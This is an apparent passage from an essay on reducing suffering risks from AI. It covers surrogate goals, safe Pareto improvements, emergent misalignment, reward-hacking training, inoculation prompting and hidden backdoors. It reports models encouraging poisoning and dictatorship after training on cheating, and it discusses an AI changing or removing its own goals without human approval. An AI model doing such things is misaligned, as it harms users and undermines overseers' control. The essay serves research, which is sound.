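Suppose the target gives in to either threat 90% of the time. The threatener expects to gain 7 units from the original threat and 7.1 from threatening to make the sphere, because the sphere takes slightly fewer resources to make, so it chooses the sphere. The target's expected loss falls from 109 units to 9. The target still loses resources to extortion, but no minds suffer when it refuses.

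This works only if the threatener believes the target cares about the sphere. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that we usually learn what agents value by watching what they do. If an AI never uses resources to prevent spheres, it won't seem to care about them, but any resources it does use for this are wasted. Developers might avoid this problem by making an AI's goals open to inspection.

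The target also may not know how much the threatener would lose by making the sphere. If the loss is actually 25 units, the threatener expects only 6.5 from that threat and goes back to threatening to create suffering minds. The target could prevent this by giving in to sphere threats more often, but extortion would then be more profitable and might become more common. Making threats less profitable is risky too, because threateners might punish the target for adopting the surrogate goal, and they would direct that punishment at what it originally cared about.

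Baumann suggests that a surrogate goal might also protect against reversed goals. If an AI cared most about preventing platinum spheres, a sign error would lead it to fill the universe with them instead of torment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought of a similar safeguard independently, objected that the AI would not want to keep such a goal. It might remove the goal to avoid being threatened, or add another surrogate. Baumann replies that the AI could also value keeping its modified goals.

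### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) studied SPIs for people who have representatives play a game for them. The people agree to limit their representatives' options and to have them value the outcomes differently, in a way that guarantees nobody does worse. AIs could similarly agree to bargain as usual but, if bargaining fails, to settle the dispute with a simulated war instead of a real one. They would not first have to agree on a fair division.

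Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through a version of the game of Chicken in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Before playing, they agree to choose between symbolic versions of these moves and let the result determine their real moves and how much they pay each other.

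Under their agreement, every payoff moves halfway towards 5. A player who would have got 1 now gets 3, and one who would have got 5 still gets 5. If both choose the symbolic dare, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of the real collision, and otherwise both swerve. Each then expects −2 instead of −9. The incentives keep the same structure, so the players should make the same choices, and neither expects to do worse, whatever they both choose. But the collision can still happen, so an SPI may leave a considerable risk of disaster. In randomly generated games, allowing such payments made SPIs available much more often.

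Language models can follow a surrogate goal, at least in simple cases. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) used 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person a model works for. For example, someone threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking that person's business. In a matching version, the threat is only to burn $100. The aim was for the model to give in equally often to both threats.

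Instructing the model to do this worked poorly. Further training worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure in which the model checks for a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat, and responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

The researchers also tested 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, while further training changed them by about 9%. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and could only give in or refuse. The experiment had no independent threatener, so it didn't test whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

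### Why AIs might not adopt them

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default but worries that early decisions could prevent it. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the surviving AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for such emergencies would solve this, though it would have to be narrow enough that a misaligned AI couldn't use it to justify other changes.

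An AI might also refuse an available SPI. It might see a risk that others would demand more once conflict became less harmful, or that they would exploit its willingness to take part. Two AIs might insist on different SPIs, which would recreate the bargaining problem. A 2026 post listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page adds that an AI may refuse in order to signal that it is aggressive.

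SPIs could increase suffering if they lead AIs to demand more. Suppose an AI gets into conflict with 1% of those it bargains with. It then adopts an SPI that makes conflict harmless when both sides use it, so it demands more and gets into conflict with 3%. If half of that 3% don't use the SPI, harmful conflicts rise from 1% to 1.5%.

One safeguard is for an AI to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart uses SPIs. DiGiovanni notes that this may not be enough. An AI that expects most others to use SPIs might demand 60% of a resource from everyone, even though it would have demanded only 50% from a counterpart it knew would refuse. A stricter rule would hold it to 50%, but researchers disagree about whether it is necessary.

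In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) studied when each player would choose to take part in a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). According to DiGiovanni's agenda, they found conditions under which all the agents prefer the same SPI and none does worse than if it had given the others everything they demanded. The agents must commit independently, be able to verify how others would have responded to different commitments, and not expect those who refuse the SPI to bargain harder. Real AIs may not meet these conditions.

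In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk estimated that only about two and a half full-time workers were working on these questions, and its *Summer Update 2026* names limited staff as the main obstacle to progress.

If safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) work as intended, almost any moral view can support them, because they make the results of failed bargaining less terrible without requiring anyone to decide whether a larger population is better.

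### Training AIs not to be malicious

An AI that enjoys cruelty or wants revenge could cause suffering even without a conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* therefore studies how training produces sadism, spite and a desire to punish. It defines a persona loosely as a collection of tendencies that go together. Training a model to show some of these tendencies may bring out the others, as in the emergent misalignment experiments.

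Two experiments from 2025 show that training on innocuous-looking examples can make a model misaligned. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks such as writing poetry. After this training, one model, GPT-4.1, wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. Anders Cairns Woodruff trained the same model to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and it gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original emergent misalignment work.

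Inoculation prompting tries to stop unwanted traits from spreading by adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leaving it out when people use the model. In a toy experiment by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, there was less pressure during training to change the model's general habits. The method also reduced emergent misalignment.

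The Center on Long-Term Risk has since reported several side effects. Riché and Warncke (2026) found that a model may learn to show even the desired traits mainly when the training instruction is present. Varying the instruction's wording across examples reduced this problem but made the unwanted traits more common.

The trait can also survive as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain prompts trigger. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) found that prompts resembling the training instruction could still bring it out. They reduced this by leaving the instruction out of examples they were confident were safe. Those examples were only 5% of the data, but they were repeated until they made up a quarter of the training.

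In another method, developers train a removable component, called an inoculation adapter, on the unwanted trait and attach it while the model learns its main task. They discard it before anyone uses the model. Across nine experimental setups, these adapters offered better trade-offs between keeping good traits and suppressing bad ones, though the size of the improvement was uncertain. Versions that kept more of the good traits generally suppressed the bad ones less well and left more backdoors.

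For s-risks, a rare backdoor could matter more than a small improvement in average behaviour. A model that behaves kindly in almost every test but sadistically after an unusual prompt could be very dangerous if someone who knew the prompt used it. People may also learn how to create malicious traits from methods for removing them.

Research on model personas may not apply to the AIs that matter most. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* acknowledges that very powerful AIs might have personas unlike any human's, or that intense training might produce the same traits whatever persona a model starts with. In 2026 the organisation narrowed its persona work to malevolent personas.

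Nearly everyone would prefer an indifferent misaligned AI to a sadistic one. The Center would also prefer a misaligned AI that stays on Earth to one that settles space. This second preference is more controversial, because a classical utilitarian who expected the AI to create more happiness than suffering would want it to settle space.

### Keeping malevolent people from power

A sadistic dictator with an obedient AI would be dangerous even if the AI had no malicious traits. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, 2020) focuses on people who combine psychopathy, narcissism, manipulativeness and sadism. It proposes research on hard-to-fake tests for these traits, and political reforms that would make it harder for such people to gain power. Security inside AI companies serves a similar purpose by making a powerful model harder to steal or misuse.

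Screening candidates for malevolence could help the people it is meant to keep out of power. A ruler could use a personality test to discredit rivals, and whoever controlled the test would gain power over who may lead. If malevolence is rare, even a fairly accurate test used honestly could flag mostly people who are not malevolent. Suppose 1% of candidates are malevolent, and a test correctly classifies 90% of them and 90% of everyone else. Of 1,000 candidates, it would flag 9 of the 10 malevolent ones and 99 of the others, so only about one in twelve of those flagged would be malevolent.

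Reforms that limit what any leader can do don't require anyone to identify the dangerous individuals. But they may make it harder for a well-meaning government to stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. Almost every moral view supports the aim of preventing malevolent rule, because malevolent rulers harm people alive today as well as future populations.

### Widening moral concern

People who care about animals and digital minds will probably be less willing to mistreat them for convenience. Wider moral concern could therefore reduce incidental s-risks and might lead our descendants to help wild animals on other planets. Such values could matter for a very long time if powerful AIs preserve them.

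Vinding argues in *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* that expanding the moral circle could backfire. People who care about wild animals often want to protect habitats, which also preserves the suffering there. People who care about digital minds might want to create as many happy ones as possible, and some of those minds could end up suffering.

Suppose a civilisation with little concern for digital minds creates 10^20 of them, of whom 1% suffer terribly. A more caring civilisation halves that proportion but creates three times as many minds because it values their lives. The number of victims then rises from 10^18 to 1.5×10^18. The second civilisation is much better on the total view if the other minds are happy, but worse on a view that counts only suffering.

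Concern for digital minds also gives more leverage to anyone who threatens to create ones that suffer. A campaigner could respond by promoting concern about suffering instead of a general wish for more sentient life. This would reduce the risk of creating more victims, but the campaign would appeal less to people who value happy lives.

### A moratorium on artificial suffering

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) responds to the risk that digital minds will suffer with a stricter proposal, a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Researchers would use the time to learn what makes a system able to suffer, and governments could then replace the ban with more precise rules.

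Without such a ban, a company might make a trillion copies of a system before discovering that they suffer. But a ban on knowingly taking the risk could reward ignorance, because a company that never investigated whether its systems were conscious could say it knew of no danger, while a careful competitor would have to stop.

A badly enforced ban might also leave the work to secretive groups with less concern for welfare, or block experiments that could have led to painless designs. The ban would have to hold during the years when many of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expect the first digital mind.

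Views on population ethics affect how long a ban seems worthwhile. A classical utilitarian might accept a delay to make future digital minds happier, but a permanent ban could prevent an enormous number of good lives. Someone who sees no loss if those lives never exist has much less reason to lift the ban.

### Compromise instead of extinction

Authors whose views favour an empty world over a future with terrible suffering still reject trying to cause extinction. Violence would wrong its victims and turn people against efforts to reduce suffering. A failed attempt could leave survivors with worse values in a more hostile world, and even a successful one might not leave the universe empty. Anyone uncertain about ethics also has reason to distrust an argument for irreversible killing.

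Some s-risk reducers recommend cooperating with people who want a large future. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that groups with different values can often do better by sharing influence than by fighting for complete control. For example, if one group cares most about settling space and the other about how the settlers treat sentient beings, each can give up what matters less to it.

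Suppose a vote on whether to settle space is evenly balanced. The supporters value settlement at 100 units, and the opponents value it at −100 because of the suffering they expect. Both value staying on Earth at zero. The groups could instead agree to settle space with safeguards that reduce settlement's value to the supporters by 5 units and prevent 90% of the suffering.

| | Supporters' expected value | Opponents' expected value |
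|---|---|---|
| Vote with a 50% chance of settlement | 50 | −50 |
| Settlement with safeguards | 95 | −10 |

Both groups prefer the agreement, but its terms depend on their power. If the opponents had only a 2% chance of winning the vote, the supporters could expect 98 units without a deal and would refuse safeguards that took away 5. They might still accept safeguards that took away 1. A small suffering-focused movement should therefore look for measures that prevent a great deal of suffering while taking little from anyone else.

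The agreement also has to last. If there were a 50% chance that later generations abandoned the safeguards, the opponents' expected value would fall to −55, which is worse than what they could expect from the vote. The people who made the deal may be dead by then, and the digital minds it was meant to protect would have had no say in it. AIs that could make binding commitments might make the agreement last, but they could also make a bad agreement permanent.

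Someone who mainly cares whether any torment occurs would reject the deal even if the safeguards lasted, because it makes some torment certain. Cooperation still appeals to people who care about the amount of suffering, as long as they can trust the other side to keep its promises. Cooperation may also be worthwhile without an explicit bargain, because people are more likely to listen to a movement that respects what they value.

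| Proposal | Mechanism it targets | Main way it could backfire | Dependence on contested population ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Indifferent AI causing suffering as a side effect | More near misses and more power for cruel users | Moderate: the value of future happy lives can outweigh the added risk |
| Surrogate goals and other SPIs | Threats and destructive conflict between AIs | Bolder demands and more extortion | Low |
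| Training against malicious personas | Sadism, spite and revenge in AIs | Hidden backdoors and knowledge that others can misuse | Low for malice, high for discouraging space settlement |
| Keeping malevolent people from power | Deliberate cruelty by human rulers | Misuse of screening against rivals | Low |
| Wider moral concern | Neglect of animals and digital minds | Larger populations with more victims | High: views disagree about whether extra happy lives make up for extra victims |
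| Moratorium on artificial suffering | Accidental creation of suffering minds | Deliberate ignorance and less careful secret research | Moderate for a delay, high for a permanent ban |
| Compromise with people who want a large future | Neglect of suffering during expansion | Expansion goes ahead but the safeguards fail | Moderate: each side can keep its view, but views differ on which terms are acceptable |
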